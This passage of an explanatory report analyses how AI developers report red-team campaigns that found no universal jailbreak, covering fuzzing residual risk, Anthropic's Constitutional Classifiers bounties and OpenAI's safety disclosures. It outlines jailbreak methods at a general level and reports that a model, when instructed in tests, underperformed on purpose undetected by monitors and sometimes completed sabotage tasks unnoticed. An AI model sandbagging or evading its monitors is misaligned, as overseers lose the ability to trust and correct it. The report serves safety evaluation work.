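where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the formula on a simulated codebook with 17,576 possible keys, some much more common than others. After 2,000 draws, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1 per cent. In the next 1,000 draws, 41.2 per cent of the keys had not appeared in the first 2,000.

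For a fuzzer, an observation is one input, and its "species" is the path it takes through the program's code. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of such paths had fallen to 95 and the chance to about 8 in ten million. The program never crashed. A crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme calls this the residual risk.

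With no crashes in 63.6 million independent inputs, the zero-failure bound would give an upper limit of about one in 21 million, well below 7 in a million. The count of rare paths is still useful because it shows how much unfamiliar behaviour the fuzzer is still finding, and so whether another day of testing is likely to reveal anything new.

The original formula can greatly overestimate risk when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input may reach many new pieces at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece seen only once. There are three, which gives an estimate of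 0.03. On eight real programs, the typical error of their estimate was a fifth of the original formula's. The original formula's overestimates waste testing time but don't make a program look safer than it is.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that such borrowing from ecology works at all. A biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. According to Spring, this method fails for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the catches must be independent but a program's outputs are not.

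The difficulty of identifying crashes matters less for Böhme's estimate than for a count of vulnerabilities, because the fuzzer identifies paths automatically and a clean campaign has no crashes to sort. The objection about independence is stronger, because modern fuzzers build new inputs from promising earlier ones, which makes the inputs depend on each other. Böhme acknowledges this and tested the estimates on six programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the campaigns went on, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they would be accurate for other programs.

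Spring and Böhme also answer different questions. Spring asks how many vulnerabilities remain, and argues from the theory of computation that no general procedure can list them all and that there are probably always more. Böhme estimates how likely a given fuzzer is to find something new with its next input, and states that the result holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A program with hundreds of vulnerabilities in code the fuzzer almost never reaches will still have a tiny residual risk by this measure. The estimate also covers only faults that the testing tools can detect. A memory-error detector won't flag an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's rights.

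### An attacker needs only one success

An attacker can choose inputs that the testers were unlikely to try. Suppose the shop's agent issues a refund whenever a message contains a particular phrase, and one typical message in a million contains it. A tester who sends 100,000 typical messages has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean result, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.003 per cent. That limit is correct for typical messages, but a former employee who remembers the phrase can get a refund with the first message. If the former employee posts the phrase on a forum, anyone who reads it can do the same.

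A bound on the success rate for one set of inputs doesn't limit the rate for another unless something connects the two. Kaur looked for such a connection by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary users. No large public collection of real attackers' prompts seems to exist, so it is unknown how well the benchmarks represent them.

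Even an attacker with no special knowledge can succeed by making many more attempts than the red team did. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, a test of 400 attempts will very probably be clean, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

Attacks with several steps are harder to judge because the risk depends on what the attacker loses when a step fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests in which an AI agent attempts each step of a dangerous task from a prepared starting point. They reanalyse a published result in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They ask how many single-step attempts an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent.

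If the agent has to start over after every failure, the 40 failures support a limit of 169 attempts at 97.5 per cent confidence, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, they support a limit of only 10 attempts. The limits differ because an agent that starts over needs four successes in a row, and in ten attempts such a run can start at only seven points, while an agent that keeps its progress can succeed on any four of the ten, which can be chosen in 210 ways.

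Both limits depend on the untested assumption that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause can make this assumption false. Suppose that in one run out of ten, some hidden condition makes every step succeed, and that in the other nine every step fails. Tests of single steps in fresh runs would show a 10 per cent success rate at each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 per cent chance of completing a two-step task, but the real chance is 10 per cent. If an attacker can identify the condition and bring it about, the chance rises to 100 per cent.

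## How have AI developers reported campaigns that found no universal jailbreak?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported campaigns that looked for a universal jailbreak and found none. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so for most or all of a set of forbidden questions. AI developers pay particular attention to universal jailbreaks because an attacker who needs a model's help with every step of a long and dangerous task gains little from a jailbreak that works on only one question.

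The fullest public record concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around a model. In the original design, one filter checks the user's input and another checks the model's reply as it is being written, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trains the filters on examples that an AI model generates from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The company has published results for several versions, so readers can compare its reports of finding no universal jailbreak with what other testers found later.

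### The first clean result

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI model scored each answer against a list of the facts that an unguarded model usually gave. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

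None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions by this standard. Sharma and colleagues also published how close participants came, which makes the result more useful. Nine reports answered more than six questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across several reports. Four reports answered the hardest question, and more than 30 answered the easiest.

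In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues give the effort as "over 3,000 estimated hours". The full estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the figure in the abstract comes from the low end. Using the low end is sensible because the estimate relies partly on participants' self-reported hours, which the researchers warn may be too high.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal gaps in the protection. The programme also paid for partial successes, and readers of the full paper can count them. His criticism applies better to the headline, which omits the nine reports that answered seven or more questions.

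One participant did appear to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged the reply as harmful. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a universal jailbreak because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable if the campaign was testing only the filter. But a real attacker faces the whole guarded system, and by that standard the campaign may have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues disclose the incident in a footnote, where they also advise testing the surrounding software as well as the filters, so readers can decide for themselves whether it counts.

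The scoring had weaknesses too, and Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited those rather than weaknesses in the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long replies that scored points through sheer length. Many of the counted successes were therefore probably less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. However, participants earned their money once their answers had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

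To estimate what the result means for a real project, Sharma and colleagues also assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60 per cent of the steps, like their best participant, and partial information at the rest. The chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the steps are independent, but an attack that works on one question may well work on a similar one. They present the model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

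The most important limit is that the bounty hunters tested a system almost nobody would have wanted to use, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests with prepared jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, but the bounty hunters never attacked this version. Sharma and colleagues report the two results separately. Combining them would wrongly imply that the practical version had also undergone thousands of hours of human testing.

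### A public challenge with a different result

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

No participant answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the attack for several questions. The other two answered every question, but neither used one strategy that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it could have accurately reported a second campaign that found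 no universal jailbreak.

The two campaigns' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the first could have found no universal jailbreak even if a similar effort would usually find one. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once in 3,700 hours, as they did in the challenge, a campaign of 4,720 hours would find none about 28 per cent of the time (e^(−4,720/3,700)). The discovery rate is very rough because it is based on one discovery, and the two campaigns used different questions and rules.

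Anthropic names two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although normally it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. Both points are fair, but the challenge was also harder in one way, because real attackers have more than seven days.

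Anthropic also reports the grader's mistakes in the post. The grader refused to score about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26 per cent of all grading decisions. It rechecked the submissions of the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, which were the most likely to change the result.

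### Two weaknesses in the earlier design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) opens with two weaknesses that Anthropic's further testing had found in the two-filter design. The input filter could miss a harmful request whose parts were scattered through a longer, harmless-looking text. The output filter judged replies without seeing the question, so it could miss a reply whose meaning depended on the question.

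Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the attacks reduced the model's ability. Disguising requests and replies tends to make a model less capable, and an attacker gains little from confused answers. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 per cent right. Under two of these attacks, its score fell to 32.3 and 49 per cent. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the first attack removed most of the model's ability, while the second left a good deal of it. Because the damage varied, they concluded that attackers could probably find versions that do less. They therefore treated the weaknesses as a reason to change the design, even though the known attacks made the model less capable.

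The new filter reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Because this costs more computing power, they then developed cheaper versions. The two-stage version sends only suspicious conversations to the more expensive filter. The final version, for everyday use, makes its first check with a simple calculation on the guarded model's own internal signals. The bounty hunters attacked all four systems, each time with eight questions:

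| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks that bounty hunters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gives. Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. Unlike the 2025 prototype, this version refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic, so the clean result applies to a system that people can use.

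The first row covers the same basic design in which testers found no universal jailbreak in January 2025, but with newer filters set to refuse far fewer harmless requests. People found four universal jailbreaks in this version and reported that each took 27 hours on average.

### How many questions make a jailbreak universal?

The claim that the production version had no universal jailbreak depends on a precise definition: one attack must answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. With a slightly lower bar, the result changes:

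| What one attack has to achieve | Bounty hunters' result for the production version |
|---|---|
| At least half the detail on all eight questions | None |
| At least half the detail on six or more questions | One |
| At least half the detail on one to five questions | Number not given |

Cunningham and colleagues aren't consistent about the definition. A footnote to their introduction defines universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries". Six out of eight is a majority, so the one high-risk vulnerability could count as a universal jailbreak by that definition, and the campaign would then have found one. Sharma and colleagues had written "the vast majority", and it is arguable whether six out of eight meets that standard.

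The required level of detail also differs between the abstract and the results section. According to the abstract, no attack got answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail to an undefended model". In the results section, the threshold is half that detail. The second statement is stronger because it also rules out attacks that got at least half the detail but not all of it. Someone who read only the abstract might think that an attack with 60 per cent of the detail on every question would not have counted as a universal jailbreak.

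The same problem makes the two-stage result hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues write that no single jailbreak answered every question "at a level of detail similar to a model without safeguards", but they don't repeat the half-detail standard there. If they meant the phrase literally, the zero in the first table was counted by a stricter standard for what qualifies as a jailbreak than the other systems' results were.

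A strict definition of success is defensible because the filters exist to prevent universal jailbreaks, and counting every partly useful reply would obscure them. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is a good addition because it includes attacks that narrowly missed the definition. The 2025 paper went further by giving the whole distribution of results, but the 2026 paper has no equivalent for attacks that answered five questions or fewer.

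### Is the production version more robust?

Cunningham and colleagues say the production version was the most robust of the systems they evaluated. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. The conditional binomial test, a standard test for comparing two small counts, shows that a single discovery gives little support to their claim.

The test starts from the assumption that two systems are equally vulnerable. Bounty hunters found six high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage and production versions together. The production version received 198,000 of the 767,000 attempts, or about 26 per cent. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each discovery would have a 26 per cent chance of falling in the production version. The probability that it would get at most one of the six is

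0.742⁶ + 6 × 0.258 × 0.742⁵ ≈ 0.17 + 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The one-sided p-value is about 0.5, meaning that if the two systems were equally robust, the production version would still look at least this good about half the time. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think the production version is more robust than the two-stage version.

The same calculation comparing the production version (one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts) with the original two-filter design (13 in 695,000) gives a p-value of about 0.15. This suggests an improvement but is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The production version's rate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 2.8 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts, which includes the old design's measured rate of 1.87.

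The campaign was too small to show whether the production version had a lower rate of discoveries than the two-stage version. Even if the bounty hunters had found nothing in the production version, the p-value for the comparison would have been about 0.22 (0.742⁵). At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts should produce fewer than two discoveries on average, so finding none would not be unusual.

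The evidence is somewhat better for the change that all three newer systems share, which is reading the reply together with the question. Together, these systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design (p ≈ 0.045). This p-value deserves some caution, because grouping the systems after seeing their results makes a low value easier to find.

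All these calculations treat attempts as independent, which is unrealistic because the 198,000 attempts took 1,736 hours, or about half a minute each. If a few people found the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design using the same idea, the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values indicate.

Anthropic also changed the rules before the last two campaigns. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their scoring lists, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. The smaller rewards for partial attacks may have discouraged people from submitting the attacks on six or seven questions that the comparison counts, while the sample questions probably made attacks easier to develop. It is unclear which effect was larger, so the fairer comparison, with a p-value of 0.51, is between the last two systems, which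 were tested under the same rules.

Discovery times don't support the claim either. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production version's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time for any system. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all of them are equally difficult. The two-stage version's vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the production version's 30. In an appendix, they acknowledge that measures like these depend more on the amount of testing than the discovery rate does, and say this is why they rely mainly on the rate.

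The production version uses about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage version, and the campaign found no sign that this made it weaker. That result is valuable to a company that has to run the filters on all its traffic, but a campaign this small could have missed a substantial loss of robustness.

### Universal jailbreaks in a footnote

Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, in a sentence that begins with "crucially". In a footnote to that sentence, they add that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

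By the beginning of 2026, testers had found universal jailbreaks in all three systems that preceded the production version. The bounty programme had found them in two but missed them in the third, the two-stage version. That version became an accidental positive control, because the same kind of people had attacked it under the same rules as the production version. They made 569,000 attempts on it without finding what the experts found. The clean result for the production version comes from about a third as many attempts.

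The paper has no matching footnote for the production version, so the experts may have attacked it and failed, or they may not have tried. The acknowledgements list three outside groups, including the British and American government institutes for AI testing, that attacked "various versions" of the system, but don't specify which versions. A failed attempt by the people who had broken the previous version would be much better evidence of robustness than another bounty campaign that found no universal jailbreak.

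Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the footnote, since the experts worked outside the programme and few readers would have known about them. But its placement is unfortunate, because somebody who reads only the main text will believe that the two-stage version withstood every attack.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against the input filter that OpenAI used with GPT-5. The institute called an attack universal if it also worked on harmful questions that its researchers hadn't used to develop it. This definition is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because Anthropic's bounty hunters could adjust an attack to the same questions used to judge it. The institute's questions covered only biological misuse, so its findings can't be added to the counts from the bounty programme.

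### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. It published two accounts of its safety testing on the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the testing in about two pages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the full document, and like other developers' system cards, it describes the new model's abilities and tests. The table compares both with Anthropic's paper.

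| | Production version in Cunningham and colleagues | OpenAI's overview | OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | Not given | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated search; no hours for outside testers |
| Access | The guarded model, with sample questions and scoring lists | Not given | Outside testers saw which safeguard had blocked them; internal testers also saw the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies |
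| Success criterion | All eight questions at half the detail | Not given | A gain in forbidden help, then a check on how much ability the model loses; no threshold given |
| Known jailbreaks | One attack on six or seven of the eight questions | None described | New jailbreaks, with countermeasures still under test; no itemised list |

The overview says that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. A reader can't tell from this how hard the testers tried to jailbreak the model. The overview links to the full card, but many people will read only the overview.

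The same overview gives more detail about monitoring than about jailbreaks. In one of its seven points, OpenAI states plainly that Astra has become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. In tests that instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI specifies the conditions under which this happened and notes that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

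OpenAI's system card for Astra is much better. It reports that four private firms tested the model's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI looks first at whether an attack obtains help that its policies forbid, and then at how much of its ability the model keeps. For cyber attacks, it measures the remaining ability with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to exploit known software flaws. Like Anthropic's science questions, this separates a dangerous jailbreak from one that leaves the model too impaired to help. But OpenAI doesn't give the threshold an attack had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how close the four firms came.

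OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company put countermeasures in place and was still testing them against new attacks. The internal testers had an advantage because they could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies. Their success against at least one version of the same safeguards makes the four firms' clean result less reassuring. It is unclear from the card whether the firms worked before or after the countermeasures were added. If they worked before, they missed existing weaknesses.

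OpenAI's published figures aren't enough to tell whether Astra received more or less testing than the GPT-5.6 models. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, measured in the capacity of one common type of chip. The corresponding figure for Astra is 200,000, but OpenAI describes it as one measured portion of the work and leaves out the computing power that the attacking programs used. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same budget.

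OpenAI also published results from tests that did not search for universal jailbreaks. In a separate post, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card covers a fixed set of attack prompts, and OpenAI warns that earlier models were bound to do badly on them because it had designed the prompts to defeat those models. An attacking program that was not used in Astra's training wrote half of the prompts, which is a useful check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks.

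In another test, an attacking program adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI reports the results for different values of n, so readers can see how well the model resists more persistent attackers. These tests leave out the filters that protect the model in normal use, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, measured how much still gets through the complete safeguards. It found that a guarded version of Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17.1 per cent that Astra did not refuse are not all dangerous, since SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that replies of this kind vary greatly in risk.

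OpenAI doesn't list the jailbreaks that remain open. It describes the card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers, and acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model itself behaves as intended: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The jailbreak section has no similar caution beside the four firms' clean result, though it would apply equally there.

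### Reporting access and known jailbreaks

Testers' access is the easiest of these items to report well. In 2025, OpenAI published a list of what it had given UK AISI to search for universal jailbreaks in its biological safeguards: unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately. The list lets readers judge how far the testers' access differed from an ordinary user's, and publishing it gave attackers little they could use.

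One of Anthropic's risk reports discusses known jailbreaks without describing them. It has a separate section on the threat from "highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks", with a subsection on how available they are and what has been done about them. This separates jailbreaks that attackers may already have from the results of the company's own tests.

A developer can also report how it compensates for a weakness it hasn't fixed. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, Anthropic writes that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, while it continues working to make its filters more robust. It says the filters will therefore block some harmless requests.

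## What should the report say about the weaknesses that remain?

AI developers largely decide for themselves what to publish about a red-team campaign. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no standard procedure or requirement for reporting the results. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six. They released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise and a selection from the other two. Developers usually disclosed what they spent when they hired crowdworkers, but not when they hired experts.

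Two years later, Kaur wrote that there were still no field-level standards. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine documents gave the information needed to judge how far the trials depended on each other.

Product certification has had firmer rules for much longer. For every exploitable or residual vulnerability, Common Criteria requires evaluators to describe the vulnerability and report how they came across it, which security requirement it breaks, whether it is exploitable or residual, and the five scores for the effort an attack would take. A red team can borrow most of this list, but it also needs a class for weaknesses the campaign left unresolved.

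A report on a campaign without an exploit should have three separate parts:

1. The result, with the strongest claim that it supports.
2. The design's remaining weaknesses, each marked exploitable, residual or unresolved.
3. The limits of the campaign's set-up.

The first part should also list the number of weaknesses of each class in the second part. Many readers stop after the first page, and a campaign can end with no exploit even though its testers know of a weakness that a customer could use immediately.

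### The strongest claim that the result supports

A clean result applies to one version of the design in one configuration, so the report should include both in its claim. Certificates for security products already include this limit. Italy's cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, states on a Common Criteria certificate that the certificate applies "only to the specific version and release of the product" in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated. The holder also has to read the certificate together with the full certification report.

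How much the team may claim depends on the size of the test and on how rare the harm is. Kaur ranks the possible claims by strength. The weakest is an upper limit on the harm rate, which a clean test of any size can provide, and the strongest is a hundredfold fall in the odds that the design is unsafe. The team reports the strongest claim that its test supports.

A clean run of AdvBench reaches the tenfold rung if an unsafe model would produce the harm in 1 per cent of its answers, but only the lowest rung if it would do so in 0.01 per cent. A developer could truthfully write "We observed no harmful outputs" in both cases. Kaur wants developers to state the upper limit in the second case instead of relying on that sentence.

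The ladder's sample sizes count prompts, so a team of human experts can't look up its campaign there, but it can use its likelihood ratio directly. The shop's ratio of 0.4 lowers the odds of an exploit by a factor of 2.5, which is a modest reduction.

### What to record about each weakness

Eight fields give the owner of a design enough information to act on a weakness or to challenge the testers' judgement of it.

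| Field | What the testers write |
|---|---|
| What it is | A fact about the design that would be true without the campaign |
| Evidence | How the testers know, and who supplied the information |
| What the team tried | The attacks and the time spent on them, or "not tried" |
| Why no exploit resulted | The defence that stopped the attack, or the lack of time, access or a working test |
| What the judgement relies on | Any other protection that keeps the weakness harmless |
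| What would change the judgement | A test result, a new feature or a different kind of attacker |
| Owner | The person who can fix the weakness or decide to live with it |
| Confidence | How sure the testers are of the class, and why |

Testers tend to neglect their records of failed attacks, and some official rules allow this. The laboratory rules of one product-labelling scheme, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, require detailed set-up and procedure only for penetration tests that succeed, and allow a high-level description of the others. If no test succeeds, the laboratory need not give those details for any of them, so nobody can check whether it tested competently.

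CSEC better handles one kind of fruitless search, the search of public databases for known flaws. Evaluators must name the databases and should also report their search terms, their criteria for dismissing irrelevant results and a shortlist of flaws that might apply. Someone who thinks the evaluator used the wrong terms can then repeat the search with better ones. A red team can make an attack repeatable in the same way by recording the idea behind it, the variants tried and the point at which the team stopped.

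The reason an attack failed can matter as much as the failure. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three of Anthropic's models with automated tools and 7,826 harmful requests. One method, which searches through many rewritten versions of a request, got harmful answers to 8.5 per cent of the requests from Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent from Fable 5. Fable 5 much more often returned no answer at all. Among the attempts that drew a reply, the rates were similar, at 10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 9.7 per cent for Fable 5.

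Fable 5's advantage against this attack therefore came mostly from staying silent. A developer who later made the model less likely to stay silent, perhaps because customers complained, could lose that advantage without noticing. If the report's entry identified silence as the protection, the developer would know about this risk before making the change.

The owner is often somebody other than the engineer who built the faulty part. If a product is safe only because a firewall blocks access to a flaw, the person who runs the firewall has to know that. In their list of questions for planning a campaign, Feffer and colleagues ask who is in charge of each countermeasure, who holds that person to account, and how anyone will check that the countermeasure works.

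Confidence means how sure the tester is of a weakness's class, not how much damage an attack could do. A tester may be certain that a weakness is residual even though an attack on it would be ruinous, or unsure about a weakness that could cost the shop £5. If two testers disagree, the entry should give both views, because an average of "exploitable" and "residual" is meaningless. The owner can also use the conditions that would change a judgement to help set a date for reviewing it.

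### Kaur's template for a clean result

Kaur proposes 22 fields for reporting a clean result, filled in once for each model and each category of harm. They describe the test and the strength of its evidence, so they fit the first and third parts of the report. None of them records a known weakness, so a team could fill in every field without mentioning the per-chat limit.

Kaur intends the template for every kind of red-teaming, but some fields have little meaning for a single campaign by human experts. The table groups the main fields by where they are useful.

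| Fields | Expert campaign | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm, threat model and method of attack | Essential | Essential |
| Trial unit, number of trials and number of successes | Essential; the unit is a whole campaign | Essential; the unit is usually a prompt |
| Success rates against unsafe and acceptable designs, with the likelihood ratio | The best measure of the evidence | Useful, though the rates are usually assumptions |
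| Evidence needed for release, with the costs and earlier odds behind it | Useful | Useful |
| Upper limit on the harm rate | Almost useless after one campaign | Useful |
| Answers per prompt, correlation and effective sample size | Not applicable to a single campaign | Essential if prompts repeat or resemble each other |
| Smallest difference the test could detect, and its power | Not applicable to a single campaign | Essential for comparing two models |
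| Similarity to real use, and results on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks | A description in words is enough | Useful as measurements |

Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely have models that could serve as a positive control, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds against it. Kaur also converts the likelihood ratio into bits, where each bit halves the odds that the design is unsafe:

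κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

With q₁ = 0.6 and q₀ = 0, the shop's campaign contributes |log₂ 0.4|, or about 1.3 bits. This number contains no more information than the ratio, but bits from independent campaigns can be added.

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a stated size. Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives harmful answers 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the old one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, the developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance would be 23 per cent. Kaur requires the developer to choose the size of the difference before the test, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick one that makes the test look powerful.

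In the last field of the template, the developer says whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable benchmark to show that it is absent and, if so, what other evidence the safety claim relies on. Kaur says current practice has no equivalent of this field.

One formula in the template divides the number of trials by the design effect. Because it defines m as the number of answers per prompt, instead of the size of a group of similar prompts, developers should enter the number of answers as the number of trials, even if the rest of the form counts prompts. For example, Claude 2 was given 328 prompts and answered each five times, so a ρ of 0.5 gives a design effect of 3. Dividing all 1,640 answers by 3 gives 547. A developer who entered 328 trials would get 109, which wrongly implies that asking each question five times provides less information than asking it once.

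### "Not run" and a measured zero

A hurried reader will take an empty cell in a results table for a zero. Franco marks untested combinations "n/r" and explains that this is different from a measured zero. The study used four kinds of attack, and an attack succeeded only if at least four of five AI judges found the answer harmful.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
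| Search through many rewritten prompts | 667 of 7,826 | 393 of 7,826 | 685 of 7,826 |
| A single persuasive rewording | 235 of 7,826 | 33 of 7,826 | 597 of 7,826 |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 333 of 4,346 | 177 of 3,766 (partial) | Not run |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 80 of 46,956 | 17 of 46,956 | Not run |
| All successes | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |

On the two kinds of attack that were run against all three models, Fable 5.1 was less robust than Opus 4.8, with attacks succeeding 8.2 per cent of the time against 5.8 per cent. The bottom row would suggest that Fable 5.1 is slightly more robust if "not run" were read as zero. Franco warns that the totals aren't comparable and bases the comparison on the shared attacks. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a different AI model generated the attacks on Fable 5.1.

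A measured zero is evidence that an attack rarely succeeds. Persuasive rewording produced no confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 on cybersecurity in about 730 attempts, a number inferred from the published percentages. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4 per cent on the success rate. That limit covers only successes the scoring could detect, and the five judges saw only answers that an earlier automatic scorer had flagged. There is no such limit for the two attacks that nobody ran on Fable 5.1.

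A report should clearly mark results from partial tests. A software fault stopped one set of attacks on Fable 5 after 27 of 55 subcategories, and Franco marks the result and calls both the 177 successes and the 4.7 per cent rate lower bounds. The number of successes is a lower bound because further testing could only have raised it, but the rate could have fallen if the model was more resistant in the other 28 subcategories. A team that stops early should therefore list what it covered so that readers can judge how well the rest would compare.

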